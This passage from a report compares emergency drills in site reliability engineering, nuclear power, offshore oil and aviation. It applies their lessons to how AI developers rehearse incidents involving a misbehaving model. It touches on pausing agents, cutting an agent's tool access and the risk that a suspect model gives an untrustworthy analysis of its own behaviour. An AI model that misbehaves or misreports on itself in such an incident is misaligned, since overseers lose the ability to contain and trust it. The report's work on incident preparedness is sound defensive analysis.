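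Any of these drills could exclude the researcher who trained the model, just as DiRT excludes experts. The team might struggle without them. The personal blog tianpan.co (2026) argues that most SRE teams still lack people who understand a model's behaviour as well as the software around it. A programme like Google's Mission Control could help. It lets any Google developer, with a manager's permission, spend six months in an SRE team and go on call, according to a speaker in an interview published by Container Solutions. An AI company could do the same with its researchers, and would then have more people who can both judge a model's answers and run an incident.

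The tests described in these books and articles involve failed equipment, absent staff, lost access or simulated attacks. None involves a misbehaving AI model, though Google may already rehearse such cases with its own model, Gemini.

### AI tools in incident triage

Google's responders increasingly start from work an AI system has already done. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a tool that gathers evidence within about two minutes of an alert and another that suggests a probable cause. An agent called AI Operator investigates alerts and repairs minor problems on its own. It needs a person's approval for critical operations, and if it can't find the cause, it hands the case over with its notes.

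A tool that suggests causes for incidents cut the average time needed to limit their harm by 10 per cent. Google measured this by comparing incidents with and without the tool, which makes the figure fairly convincing. A set of AI-built dashboards cut the time by about 44 per cent, but only for the incidents they support, so the benefit may not extend to unusual ones. Google could test its training in the same way, by giving some teams a Wheel of Misfortune drill every week and others one every month, then comparing how they handle real incidents.

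AI also complicates rollback. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect AI to multiply the number of software changes, so restoring yesterday's version could remove dozens of newer changes, including security fixes. They recommend switching off the faulty feature or quickly writing a repair, both of which require more judgement from responders than a rollback does.

The larger risk for training is that AI will handle routine incidents and leave people only the rare, difficult ones. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the scale of the work. They want engineers to design the limits within which AI agents act. In Google's *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, the interviewer asks Zelesko, who heads Google's SRE teams, what happens when a machine hands a problem back to someone with no experience of it. Zelesko replies that engineers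 still need to know the infrastructure, though at a more general level, and that AI can help teach them. He also expects them to be on call "a lot less".

This is reasonable for routine repairs, since practising a restart that software performs reliably has little value. It is harder to reconcile with Google's older warning about underload, especially when the AI tools fail. *AI in SRE*, a shorter article by Malesevic and Heiser on the same programme, reports that Google requires automated or manual backups for its agents and continuity plans for AI failures. A manual backup is useful only if somebody can still do the work, and neither article describes a drill with the AI tools switched off, although Google may hold such drills.

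A faulty configuration change once made many of Google's systems crash repeatedly, including software that engineers used for troubleshooting. Some on-call engineers went to secure rooms with backup access. The backup tools worked, but Google concluded that engineers needed to know them better and test them more often. It also said luck had helped, because the engineer who made the change happened to see the complaints and reversed it within five minutes.

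If an AI developer's triage assistant runs on the model under suspicion, shutting the model down also removes the assistant, while leaving it on means trusting the model's analysis of its own behaviour. Google has a "Red Button" that lets engineers pause everything its agents are doing in live systems. Starting a drill by pressing it and turning off the investigation tools would show how well the on-call engineers can work without the agents or the tools.

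## Nuclear power plants: graded drills, night exercises and the on-shift crew

A nuclear power plant keeps a crew in its control room day and night, and that crew may have little help in the first hour of an emergency. US operators must show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the people on shift can cope until others arrive. They also hold an evaluated exercise every two years and report their responders' scores to the NRC, which publishes them. Nuclear operators have to plan for the real night crew, while Google simulates a short-handed crew by barring experts from daytime tests.

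### How the rules developed

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The plant declared a site emergency shortly before 7 a.m., almost three hours after the first alarms.

That December, the federal government moved the lead role for emergency work outside the plants from the NRC to FEMA, according to FEMA (1998). In August 1980, the NRC tightened its requirements in a final rule, *Emergency Planning* (1980), so that the public could be confident of adequate protection in a radiological emergency.

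Section 50.47 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Emergency plans*, now contains the main requirements, set out as 16 standards. Operators must keep enough staff for the first response "at all times" and be able to bring in reinforcements promptly. They must hold exercises to evaluate their response and drills to maintain key skills, then correct the deficiencies they find. *Appendix E to Part 50* of the Code gives the details. The NRC and FEMA judge emergency plans using their joint guidance, NUREG-0654.

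Plants originally had to exercise their own plans every year. The NRC changed this to every two years in 1996, despite an objection that a two-year gap would reduce proficiency. It replied that state and local governments could ask to join a plant's drills between exercises, which mainly helps the governments that ask.

The next large revision, in November 2011, added attacks on plants to the exercise programme, along with a formal analysis of whether the on-shift crew has too much to do.

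### Exercises and the drills between them

The regulations distinguish exercises, which mainly evaluate a response, from drills, which mainly build skill. In a full exercise, plant staff and state and local authorities mobilise enough people and equipment to show that they can respond to the scenario. The NRC assesses the plant's performance, and FEMA assesses the state and local authorities. Plant staff may use a simulator of their control room to avoid putting a working reactor at risk.

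| Activity | Minimum frequency |
|---|---|
| Exercise of the plant's own emergency plan | Every 2 years |
| Exercise of the outside authorities' plans | Every 2 years |
| Drill combining several main response functions | At least one between exercises |
| Test of communications with the NRC and with nearby state and local governments | Monthly |
| Test of communications between the control room, emergency centres and field teams | Yearly |

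In the drills between exercises, instructors may coach the participants, and the plant doesn't have to open all its emergency centres. The staff can work through a problem to a solution, whereas in an exercise a controller might step in to keep the scenario on course. These drills are useful for training, but a crew that succeeds with coaching hasn't shown that it could succeed alone.

Every exercise or drill that lets staff practise key skills needs a formal critique, and the operator must correct any weakness found. If an exercise doesn't test the plan satisfactorily, the operator may have to hold another.

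Exercise scenarios must vary over an eight-year cycle, which includes:

- an attack on the plant
- an accident with no radioactive release, or one too small to require public protection
- an emergency that starts in one of the two most serious classes or escalates to one quickly
- the use of procedures for extensive damage to the plant
- the integration of outside resources into the plant's response

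Operators must record which scenarios they used to cover these elements. An AI developer could use the same list with few changes. Its drill cycle could include theft of model weights, an alarming but harmless alert, an incident that is severe from the start, loss of the usual control tools, and a response that depends on an outside cloud provider.

Once instruments show that conditions have passed an emergency threshold, the crew has 15 minutes to assess, classify and declare the emergency, then another 15 minutes to notify state and local governments. In the invented drill at an AI developer, the commander declared an incident 26 minutes after the alert, which would have missed a nuclear crew's first deadline.

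Operators may not use the 15 minutes to avoid a declaration by repairing the plant. They agree the initial thresholds with state and local authorities, obtain the NRC's approval and review the thresholds with the state and local authorities every year. Such a threshold would have required OpenAI's on-call staff to declare an incident on 27 June 2026, even though they could explain the alert.

### What the rules require at night and without warning

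Neither section 50.47 nor Appendix E requires an exercise at night, on a weekend or without warning. Scenarios do not have to cover different times of day over the eight-year cycle, and the record of the cycle has to document only their content.

The expectation of night exercises came from Revision 1 of NUREG-0654, guidance issued in November 1980, which advised each organisation to plan for one exercise starting between 6 p.m. and midnight and another between midnight and 6 a.m. In a 2001 notice, FEMA summarised the other criteria for exercises, which included that they should take place in different weather conditions and that some exercises or drills should be unannounced.

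Revision 2 of NRC and FEMA's *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (2019) replaced the 1980 edition. FEMA (2019) said the new edition refocused the criteria on the overall capabilities an emergency programme needs. Both editions are guidance, so their advice on timing does not bind a plant as a regulation does.

A plant's own emergency plan is binding, so an operator that promises unannounced night drills in its approved plan has to hold them or change the plan through the proper process. California holds large AI developers to their own frameworks in much the same way. The regulator still has to make sure the promise is in the document.

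Holding every full exercise at night would be expensive, because county officials, emergency services and federal evaluators would all have to attend, and many would need time off the next day. An operator can test much of the night response separately by checking what the on-shift crew can do alone and how quickly other responders can join it.

### Whether the on-shift crew can cope alone

Since the 2011 revision, Appendix E has required a detailed analysis showing that on-shift staff with emergency duties have no other responsibilities that would keep them from performing those duties on time. A plant with enough staff overall can still fail, for example if its plan has one technician measuring radiation in two places at once.

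The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, published a standard method for the analysis (NEI, 2011). The operator first lists the accidents it must be able to handle. The NEI's sample list includes a large leak of reactor coolant, with a radioactive release serious enough that the crew must recommend measures to protect the public. It also includes a fire that forces the crew to leave the control room and shut the plant down from elsewhere.

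The operator then assigns every emergency task in each accident to someone on shift and checks whether anyone has to do two tasks at once. If so, it can reassign one, simplify the procedure or add a person to the shift.

The fire case is particularly demanding because some operators may leave their usual posts to work equipment by hand while somebody has to classify the emergency and phone the authorities. Even if a plan describes each of those jobs correctly, the people on shift may be unable to do them all.

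An AI developer could do the same analysis in an afternoon. The table below applies it to the crew in the invented 02:40 drill.

| Task in the first hour | Assigned to | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the alert is real | Analyst | None |
| Direct the response | Commander | Overlaps with the phone calls |
| Phone legal, communications and infrastructure staff | Commander | Overlaps with directing the response |
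| Cut off the agent's access to tools | Analyst | Lacks permission |
| Judge whether other copies might do the same | Researcher | Not on the rotation |
| Save the logs | Nobody | Unassigned |

The company could have used the analysis to find all of these problems without waking anyone. The after-action report missed two of them, the commander's overlapping jobs and the unassigned logs. The engineer could take over the calls, and somebody else could keep the logs. The analysis would not have revealed the silenced phone.

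A staffing analysis also depends on its estimates of how long tasks take. If the planner allows five minutes for a notification form that takes twelve, the crew may be unable to keep to the schedule in practice. The operator can check the estimates by timing an ordinary shift crew with no extra staff and no coaching. Evaluators can use the analysis to decide which moments to watch.

The AI developer's problem is harder because its on-call staff may be asleep at home when an incident starts, while a nuclear crew is awake and beside its controls. The developer's analysis should therefore begin when the alert goes out and include the time staff need to wake up, find a laptop and log in. A large developer could avoid this delay by paying a small crew to stay awake, or by splitting the rotation between time zones, as Google does.

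### Calling in the rest

The NRC defines a plant's emergency response organisation as the on-shift staff plus the augmentation staff who join them in the plant's emergency centres. The technical support centre advises the control room, the operations support centre sends out repair teams, and the emergency operations facility handles the wider response, including contact with outside authorities.

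Under the staffing table in Revision 1 of NUREG-0654, support staff would arrive in two groups, 30 and 60 minutes after the call. Revision 2 lengthened these times to 60 and 90 minutes. The table is a model, and the draft of Revision 2, NRC and FEMA's *NUREG-0654/FEMA-REP-1, Rev.2*, describes the times as something for operators to consider when writing their own plans, so a particular plant's required times may differ.

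The longer limits are more realistic for staff who live far from the plant, but the on-shift crew must manage every task alone until the first helpers arrive, which could take an hour instead of 30 minutes. An operator that wants to lengthen an augmentation time therefore needs to repeat the staffing analysis.

Operators can test augmentation in two ways. In a call-in drill, the notification system contacts off-duty staff, who reply with their availability and expected travel time. In a report-in drill, they travel to their posts. Call-in drills are easy enough to repeat often, and the operator can run one at 3 a.m. without keeping people up for long. But they rely on staff's own estimates of travel time, which tend to leave out delays such as ice, roadworks or a locked gate at the site.

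The operator should score such a drill by position, because a high response rate can hide an unfilled critical position. If 45 of 50 people answer and could arrive within an hour, but none of them is qualified to estimate radiation doses, the plant has failed the drill despite a 90 per cent response rate. The people who answer must also be fit for work, which rules out anyone who has been drinking and may rule out someone who has reached the federal limit on working hours.

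An AI developer's support staff can usually work from home, so travel is less of a problem than it is for nuclear plant staff. But a researcher who answers the phone can do little to help without access to the affected system. A call-in drill at an AI company should end when each person has logged in and completed a harmless task with the tools they would need in an incident.

The NRC inspects staffing and augmentation every two years. Under its *Emergency Response Organization Staffing and Augmentation System* (2026), the inspection should take four to five hours. The NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026) allows 80 to 85 hours for inspecting the large exercise, which is also held every two years. Staffing lists and drill records are fairly quick to check, which explains part of the difference, but the NRC still gives far more attention to the exercise than to whether a plant can call in the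 right off-duty staff.

### How the NRC scores responders

One indicator summarises how well a plant's responders perform, and another summarises how many of them practise. Both cover the previous eight quarters. Their definitions come from NEI's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (NEI 99-02, 2013), which the industry has since revised.

The first is drill and exercise performance. It counts opportunities to do three things: classify an emergency, notify the authorities, and recommend protection for the public, such as evacuation. Real emergencies count as well as drills and exercises. The formula is:

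Performance = timely and accurate actions ÷ total opportunities × 100

The second is drill participation. As NEI (2020) explained, it measures how many of the people in key emergency positions have taken part in a drill, an exercise or a real event:

Participation = key responders who took part ÷ all key responders × 100

| Indicator | Green | White | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 90% or more | 70% to below 90% | Below 70% |
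| Participation | 80% or more | 60% to below 80% | Below 60% |

Green means that the NRC continues its normal inspections. White and yellow lead to increasing scrutiny.

In the following invented example, a plant has had 72 opportunities in two years.

| Task | Opportunities | Timely and accurate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the emergency | 30 | 29 | 96.7% |
| Notify the authorities | 30 | 29 | 96.7% |
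| Recommend protection for the public | 12 | 8 | 66.7% |
| Total | 72 | 66 | 91.7% |

The plant is rated green overall even though its staff got a third of their recommendations to the public wrong or made them too late. The 60 easier opportunities outweigh the 12 that might determine whether people evacuate in time. An AI developer that adopted this indicator should report each task separately, so that prompt acknowledgement of alerts can't make up for slow decisions to stop a model.

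The plant's score can also change quickly. If a quarter with six successes out of eight replaces the oldest quarter, which had eight out of eight, the total falls to 64 out of 72, or 88.9 per cent, and the plant's rating turns white.

With so few opportunities, chance has a large effect. If each opportunity were independent, a plant whose crews have a true success rate of 85 per cent would still score green in about one in seven two-year periods. The uncertainty is probably greater, because several opportunities come from the same drill and a confused crew may get all of them wrong. The score is therefore useful for revealing serious problems but doesn't reliably distinguish an excellent plant from a mediocre one.

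The participation measure has a similar weakness. A plant with 64 key responders is rated green if 52 of them (81 per cent) have taken part in the past two years. If the other 12 are spread randomly across the duty teams, a team of five has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of them. Someone whose only drill was 23 months ago also counts the same as someone who practised last week.

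Neither formula accounts for the time of day. A plant could score 100 per cent on both indicators from weekday drills alone, so the scores cannot show whether its night crew is as good as its day crew.

### Criticisms of the programme

The best-documented criticism is that responders could predict their exercises. Under Revision 1, every full exercise had to simulate an accident that released radiation beyond the plant. Anyone who had attended a few would know that the emergency was going to get worse, however well the crew managed the reactor. This makes it easier to classify the emergency, because responders can guess which declaration comes next.

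In response, FEMA set up a task force whose aims, by its own description, included making the events and timing of exercises less predictable, varying the simulated releases and adding attacks. The NRC and FEMA then issued a supplement to NUREG-0654, which EHS Today reported would make drills more challenging and participants less likely to know what to expect. The eight-year exercise cycle has the same purpose. It includes an accident with no significant release, so that responders learn the worst might not happen, and one that escalates rapidly, without the usual gradual build-up.

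Appendix E now requires scenarios to give reasonable assurance that participants will not respond to events before they happen. But the five required elements are spread over eight years, so experienced staff may notice which one the plant hasn't used yet and expect it next. An AI developer could avoid this by choosing scenarios at random from a larger set and repeating some of them.

Another criticism is that everybody knows the date. The operator must submit an exercise scenario to the NRC at least 60 days in advance, and the outside authorities need time to arrange their staff. People can then study their procedures, avoid booking leave and make sure the strongest team is on duty. The regulator might reply that the exercise is meant to test coordination among many organisations, and that such an exercise would be almost impossible to arrange by surprise. The NRC can also have the scenario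 without participants seeing it.

That reply is convincing as long as the operator tests how staff respond to surprise events in some other way. It can hold an unannounced call-in drill without county officials, and a supervisor can give a shift crew a simulator scenario with no notice. The operator can do both between the exercises held every two years.

NRC inspectors observe three emergency preparedness activities in the year between exercises. The NRC tells them to avoid activities that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (an industry body) or a team from other plants is auditing at the time, because staff may not act as they would in a real event, and the auditors may coach them or influence the critique.

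A separate complaint is that plants' scores almost always stay green. If nearly every plant passes, the indicator gives the NRC little help in deciding which of two plants is better prepared. High scores could mean that responders are good after decades of practice, that the scenarios are too easy, or that evaluators are generous in borderline cases, and the NRC can't tell which from the score alone.

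The NRC uses the indicator's thresholds to decide when a plant needs more attention, not to rank plants, so the indicator may still be working even if plants rarely cross them. The formulas also give managers a reason to keep training people, since the participation score would eventually fall below 80 per cent if they neglected a team. And inspectors examine the plant's own critique of its exercise, so they can fault an operator that overlooks its crew's mistakes even if the score is good.

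When a score has consequences, people also argue over what counts toward it. The NRC's *FAQ Incorporated in NEI 99-02 Revision 8* lists a ruling on when staff earn participation credit during drills involving an attack. NEI (2018) proposed giving less weight to mistakes on notification forms if the authorities did not need the affected information to decide how to protect the public.

The proposal has some merit, because a wrong wind direction could send people towards the radiation, while a mistake elsewhere on the form may do no harm. But excusing small errors would raise scores that were already high. An AI developer could instead record every error and mark the ones that would have delayed containment or misled the public.

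### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The NRC is reducing its inspections and making its emergency rules more flexible. A May 2025 executive order directed it to overhaul its regulations, and a 2024 law had already called for more efficient oversight.

In February 2026, the NRC's staff proposed cutting routine inspections at a typical reactor by 38 per cent, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245 (Nuclear News, *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*, 2026). The proposal affected emergency preparedness, among other areas. The commissioners approved it on 25 March (Herrera, *Staff Requirements*, 2026).

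The NRC's new emergency preparedness inspection procedures took effect on 1 July (NRC, 2026). They replaced the indicator for sirens and other public warning systems with one that covers the readiness of emergency facilities and equipment. An AI developer might track the equivalent by testing each month whether its shutdown controls, backup accounts and emergency phone lines work.

On the same day, the NRC proposed a large set of rule changes. The most important one for drills would let existing plants apply to use a performance-based system originally written for small and new types of reactor. *Emergency preparedness for small modular reactors, non-light-water reactors*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires operators to demonstrate an effective response in drills and exercises. Operators have more freedom in how they organise the response, but the quality of the drills matters more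 because they provide much of the evidence that the arrangement works.

The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would also end the requirement that people with no direct responsibility for a plant's emergency programme review every element of it. The NRC considers these reviews redundant because its own oversight covers the same elements, but it is also reducing its inspection hours, which weakens that argument. The remaining inspections may well be better targeted, but an operator would lose the independent reviews while also being inspected for fewer hours.

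None of these proposals would add a night or unannounced exercise to the regulations. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said in July that the commissioners would probably review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

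## Offshore oil rigs: Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon

The crew of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, skipped about half of the evacuation drills it was supposed to hold in one six-month period. The crew of Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, held fire drills every week, always on the same day at the same time. Both exploded at about ten o'clock on a weekday night, Piper Alpha on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people, and Deepwater Horizon on 20 April 2010, killing 11.

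An offshore crew, like the night crew at a nuclear plant, has to handle the start of an emergency without outside help. The crew also sleeps next to the hazard and may have to escape into the sea.

### Piper Alpha: drills that ended in the wrong place

The day shift on Piper Alpha had removed a safety valve from a spare pump and covered the opening with a loosely fitted metal plate. The night shift did not know this and apparently started the spare when the main pump stopped at about 21:45. Fuel leaked out and exploded at about 22:00. Burning oil then heated the gas pipelines that joined the platform to others until they burst, the first at about 22:20. An hour later, the accommodation block slid into the sea with at least 81 men inside. Of the 226 people on board, 61 survived. Two rescuers also died.

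Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), which summarizes his report, states that the crew should have held an evacuation drill every week but recorded only 13 in one six-month period. Nobody had held a full shutdown drill in the three years before the disaster. Some survivors had never learned where the life rafts were or how to launch them.

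It is hard to estimate how much harm the missed drills did. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* reports that the inquiry thought they helped leave the crew unprepared for a disaster. But many of the men did as they were trained to do, gathering in the accommodation block and waiting. The operator, Occidental, expected helicopters to take most people off, but smoke covered the landing deck within about a minute of the first explosion. Smoke killed 109 of those who died. Another 13 drills that ended in the accommodation block would have made the crew quicker at reaching a place that became a trap. A better drill would have closed the landing deck and made someone choose another way out.

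The decision to evacuate belonged to the offshore installation manager, who commands a platform. Piper Alpha's manager appeared to be in shock and never gave the order. The inquiry found that his inaction added to the death toll, according to Newswise's *Oil platform managers competence is key to containing damage during crises*. No one can tell how many deaths it added. An early order to leave would have saved some of the men in the accommodation block, but others who did leave found fire and smoke in their way. The survivors climbed down ropes or jumped, a few from more than 50 metres.

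The managers of two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, could see the fire but kept pumping oil into a pipeline they shared with Piper Alpha. The emergency procedures relied on the platforms being able to talk to each other, but the first explosion had put Piper Alpha's radio room out of action. Tartan began to shut down production at about 22:40 and Claymore at about 23:00. Neither manager had trained for an emergency on another platform, and Cullen concluded that joint exercises would have prevented much of the delay.

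According to Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* (2018), the fire would probably have been less damaging if the neighbouring platforms had stopped producing oil sooner, because a valve on Piper Alpha had failed to close tightly and their oil flowed back into the fire beneath the gas lines. Stopping the gas sooner would almost certainly not have helped, since the pipelines already held too much of it. But they think the platform was doomed once the first gas line burst, which left managers on the neighbouring platforms about 20 minutes to stop production without any word from Piper Alpha. A joint exercise would have had to cut the radio link to prepare them for that.

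An AI developer whose agents work inside other companies' systems should likewise decide in advance who may cut the connection if the other company doesn't answer.

Some of the failures had little to do with practice. The crew had switched the fire pumps to manual to protect divers, and fire kept anyone from reaching the pumps to start them. A test in May 1988 had shown that about half of the sprinkler heads in the worst-hit part of the platform were blocked, but the replacement of the pipes was behind schedule, so the fault was still there in July.

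### British rules after Piper Alpha

Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the British government accepted them all. The main one was that each operator should write a safety case, a document showing how it controls major hazards and how people would escape, and submit it to the regulator for acceptance. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took over as regulator from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for oil production. The safety case regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to HSE.

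The reform moved away from detailed rules. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that a rule for every situation would be impossible to write and would get in the way of better methods (Hansard, 1991). The emergency regulations of 1995 accordingly set no interval for practising the emergency plan and instead require the operator to test it "as often as may be appropriate".

Those regulations are more specific about command. HSE's *Prevention of fire and explosion, and emergency response on offshore installations* explains that an operator must arrange for competent people to stay in command throughout an emergency, as far as practicable. The operator must also have enough trained people on board for the emergency duties and train everyone in what to do, including how to coordinate with responders elsewhere.

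The industry fills in the numbers itself. OGUK's *Industry Guidelines for the Management of Competence and Training in Emergency Response* (2010), which are voluntary, recommend these minimums:

| Who practises | What they do | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Installation manager | Offshore exercise with the whole emergency team | Every year |
| Installation manager | Exercise with the emergency managers on shore | Every 3 years |
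| Emergency staff on shore | At least one exercise or other practice | Every year |
| Operator | Exercise of its procedures with bodies such as the coastguard and police | Every 3 years |
| Everyone who works offshore | Further emergency training | Every 4 years |

None of these minimums specifies the time of day or whether exercises are announced in advance. Under the guidelines, operators should vary the subject of the exercises, and the listed scenarios include a terrorist threat, a collision and the loss of essential personnel. Every emergency role should have a trained substitute. Operators should also record and assess each manager's part in the exercises, then agree any improvements with managers on shore.

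Choosing the right commander remained a weak point after the inquiry. In *Selecting Managers for a Hazardous Environment*, Slaven and Flin (1994) found that companies picked installation managers mostly on past performance, appraisals and recommendations, although they were increasingly using simulated emergencies.

OGUK's guidelines now describe such a simulation. Assessors decide beforehand what response they expect at each critical point. The scenario mixes events that have a set procedure with others that require judgement, and the manager can explain each decision before the assessors reach a verdict. OGUK warns against using an assessor with a conflict of interest, such as a boss who needs the manager for the next trip offshore. An AI developer could assess its incident commanders in the same way, but it would need to guard against similar conflicts, because on a small rotation, failing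 one commander means more nights on call for the others.

The British approach lets the operator decide what "as often as may be appropriate" means, and Occidental had not kept to its own schedule. The approach therefore depends on good inspectors, and Cullen called the old inspections of Piper Alpha "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". Even so, an offshore operator needs the regulator to accept its safety case, and California's SB 53 does not require such acceptance for an AI developer's framework.

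### Deepwater Horizon: the Sunday drill

Deepwater Horizon was drilling for BP about 40 miles off Louisiana when oil and gas surged up the well at about 21:50. Of the 126 people on board, 115 escaped. The US Coast Guard investigated jointly with the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement. The Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) covers the explosions, the evacuation and the rig's safety systems.

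The investigators found that the weekly fire drill was always held on the same day and at the same time, and that drilling staff did not have to attend. The drills were usually on Sunday mornings, Press Herald reported. Judging by the rig's records, the crew did not treat them as "the real deal". The investigators concluded that the routine drills "may have led to a degree of complacency" and may have influenced the crew's lack of response to the fire.

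The claim is worded cautiously, and the evidence for it is thin. The explosions had cut the power, and the fire pumps ran only on electricity. The investigators thought the crew's decision not to fight the fire was reasonable. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* objects to excusing drilling staff from drills but argues that the practice had little effect, because nobody fought a fire. The investigators also had no similar crew with unpredictable drills for comparison. Experiments with airline pilots test the effect of predictability more directly.

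The Sunday drills also didn't test how the crew would respond at night. Fitzgerald (1990) had warned designers in *Piper Alpha lessons for life cycle safety management* not to estimate evacuation times from drills in which fit young people in tracksuits walk through warm, well-lit, familiar rooms.

### Alarm, disconnection and lifeboats

The crew of Deepwater Horizon had set some gas detectors to report to a control panel without sounding an alarm, so that false alarms would not wake people. When two detectors activated on 20 April, nobody sounded the general alarm, although the rig's procedures called for it. The bridge crew also did not shut down the engines, because they had not been trained in when to do so. The US Coast Guard thinks an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosion in the engine area.

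When everyone expects a Sunday drill, people turn out whether or not the alarm sounds. A night drill that began by triggering a real detector could have exposed the silent alarms, just as the invented 02:40 drill exposed the engineer's silenced phone.

Executives from BP and from Transocean, which owned and operated the rig, were visiting that evening. The investigators suspected that the visit had kept key people away from the well and contributed to the failure to sound the alarm. gCaptain's reviewer disagrees that it kept people away from the well, and writes that one executive noticed something wrong and offered to help, but a member of the drilling crew was confident of handling it.

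The next step was to disconnect the rig from the well, which would have cut off the fire's fuel, but there was confusion over who was in command. The installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to the well, and the master, or captain, was supposed to take over in an emergency, but nobody handed over command when the explosions began. The master already had the authority to disconnect but didn't know it, and asked the manager for permission. By then the subsea supervisor had tried to disconnect anyway. The control panel looked normal, but the supervisor concluded that the disconnect signal had never left it.

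Practice could have settled who was allowed to press the button, but it could not have fixed a broken control. OpenAI's slow stop in September 2026 also involved both a failed control and uncertain staff.

The evacuation of Deepwater Horizon was disorderly. Staff tried and failed to count heads, and several people jumped overboard instead of waiting for the lifeboats. Two lifeboats left while ten people were still on the rig. Seven of them got into a life raft, but the crew failed to release a line that tied it to the rig, and the raft threw one person out when it hit the water. The master and the other two jumped more than 50 feet into the sea. A supply ship happened to be alongside, and its rescue boat helped at least 15 survivors.

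The crew had never practised abandoning the rig in a blowout, and no regulation required them to launch a life raft in a drill. gCaptain's reviewer argues that nobody can plan for every contingency, and compares the scenario to a collision with a submarine. That is a fair point about drills in general, but a blowout is one of the most obvious dangers of drilling a well.

### Whether better drills would have saved lives

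Better evacuation drills would probably not have saved any of the 11 people who died on Deepwater Horizon. All were last seen on or near the drill floor or in the mud pits, where the crew handled drilling fluid, and the investigators believe the first explosions killed those in the drill floor area. Everyone known to have reached the evacuation survived, though better drills might have spared some of them injuries and a long jump into the sea.

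An earlier decision may have contributed more to the 11 deaths. As the well surged, the drilling crew sent the flow into a separator that could not handle the pressure, and gas spread over the deck. They could have sent it overboard instead, which the investigators think might have reduced the risk of an explosion on the rig, though the overboard pipe might also have failed. The drilling crew missed the weekly fire drill, but it would not have taught them where to send the flow.

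The case for practice is stronger for Piper Alpha than for Deepwater Horizon, because many men on Piper Alpha died waiting for an order while neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil that fed the fire. But nobody can show that a trained manager would have found a safe way out through the smoke, or that crews on the neighbouring platforms would have stopped the oil within 20 minutes if they had practised.

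The US Coast Guard recommended amending the international code for mobile drilling rigs to cover the "type, frequency, extent, randomness and evaluation criteria" of emergency drills. It also wanted US regulations to require crews to practise launching life rafts. The two recommendations are difficult to combine because a surprise raft launch at night could hurt someone, although an operator can vary the hour of a muster fairly safely. In Britain, OGUK advises operators to send lifeboat coxswains to further training when they can't practise launches realistically offshore.

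## Airline pilots: simulator checks and unexpected emergencies

Most airline pilots never face a serious emergency in flight. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* gives a recent rate of 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 40 in 1959. At the recent rate, a pilot who makes 15,000 flights in a career has about a 1 in 500 chance of being in a fatal accident. Pilots therefore get most of their emergency experience in simulators. Nobody gets hurt when a pilot makes a mistake in a simulator, whereas offshore crews risk injury when they practise launching life rafts at night.

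### Who may fly

In a proficiency check, an examiner watches a pilot fly set manoeuvres and deal with simulated failures. Under the US rule in LegalFix's *§ 121.441*, an airline may not use a captain who hasn't passed one in the past 12 months. The captain must also have passed a check or completed an approved simulator course in the past six months. The European Union's standard rules require both captains and first officers to pass a check every six months.

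| Requirement | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Captain, simulator | Check every 12 months; check or course every 6 | Check every 6 months |
| First officer, simulator | Check or course every 12 months | Check every 6 months |
| Check during an ordinary flight | Captains, every 12 months | Both pilots, every 12 months |
| Recent flying | 3 take-offs and landings in 90 days | 3 take-offs, approaches and landings in 90 days |

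US pilots also need recurrent ground and flight training every 12 months, and captains need extra flight training every six months, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile. But a proficiency check can count in place of flight training, so an airline may replace some practice with another test.

The recent-flying rule in eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* keeps pilots familiar with the aircraft but does little to prepare them for emergencies, since a pilot can meet it with three uneventful flights.

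These rules apply to each pilot individually, so an airline has to take every overdue pilot off the schedule, whereas a nuclear plant keeps its green rating for drill participation even if a fifth of its key responders have missed their drills. US airlines must keep records showing whether each pilot is up to date, and a pilot who fails a check can't return to passenger flights until they pass one. An AI developer could apply the same rule by having its scheduling software block on-call shifts for anyone who hasn't stopped a test agent in the past 90 days.

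### From set manoeuvres to evidence-based training

Traditional checks use much the same list of manoeuvres every time. This makes it easier to compare pilots fairly, but lets them prepare for particular failures in a particular form.

In February 2009, a Colgan Air plane stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and crashed, killing 50 people. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, so the pilot should lower the nose to recover. The captain raised it instead. Pilots routinely practise this recovery (Kinney, 2018, *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise in Expected and Unexpected Abnormal Flight Events*).

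Evidence-based training (EBT) is meant to prepare pilots for a wider range of problems. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, led its development from 2007, and the United Nations' aviation agency joined in 2013, according to OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and dispatchers. Airlines use flight data, safety reports and observations of ordinary flights to identify the threats and errors their crews face. They then train crews in general competencies, such as decision-making, using unscripted situations. OPSGROUP's *Expect the unexpected* compares these competencies to tools that a pilot can use on any problem.

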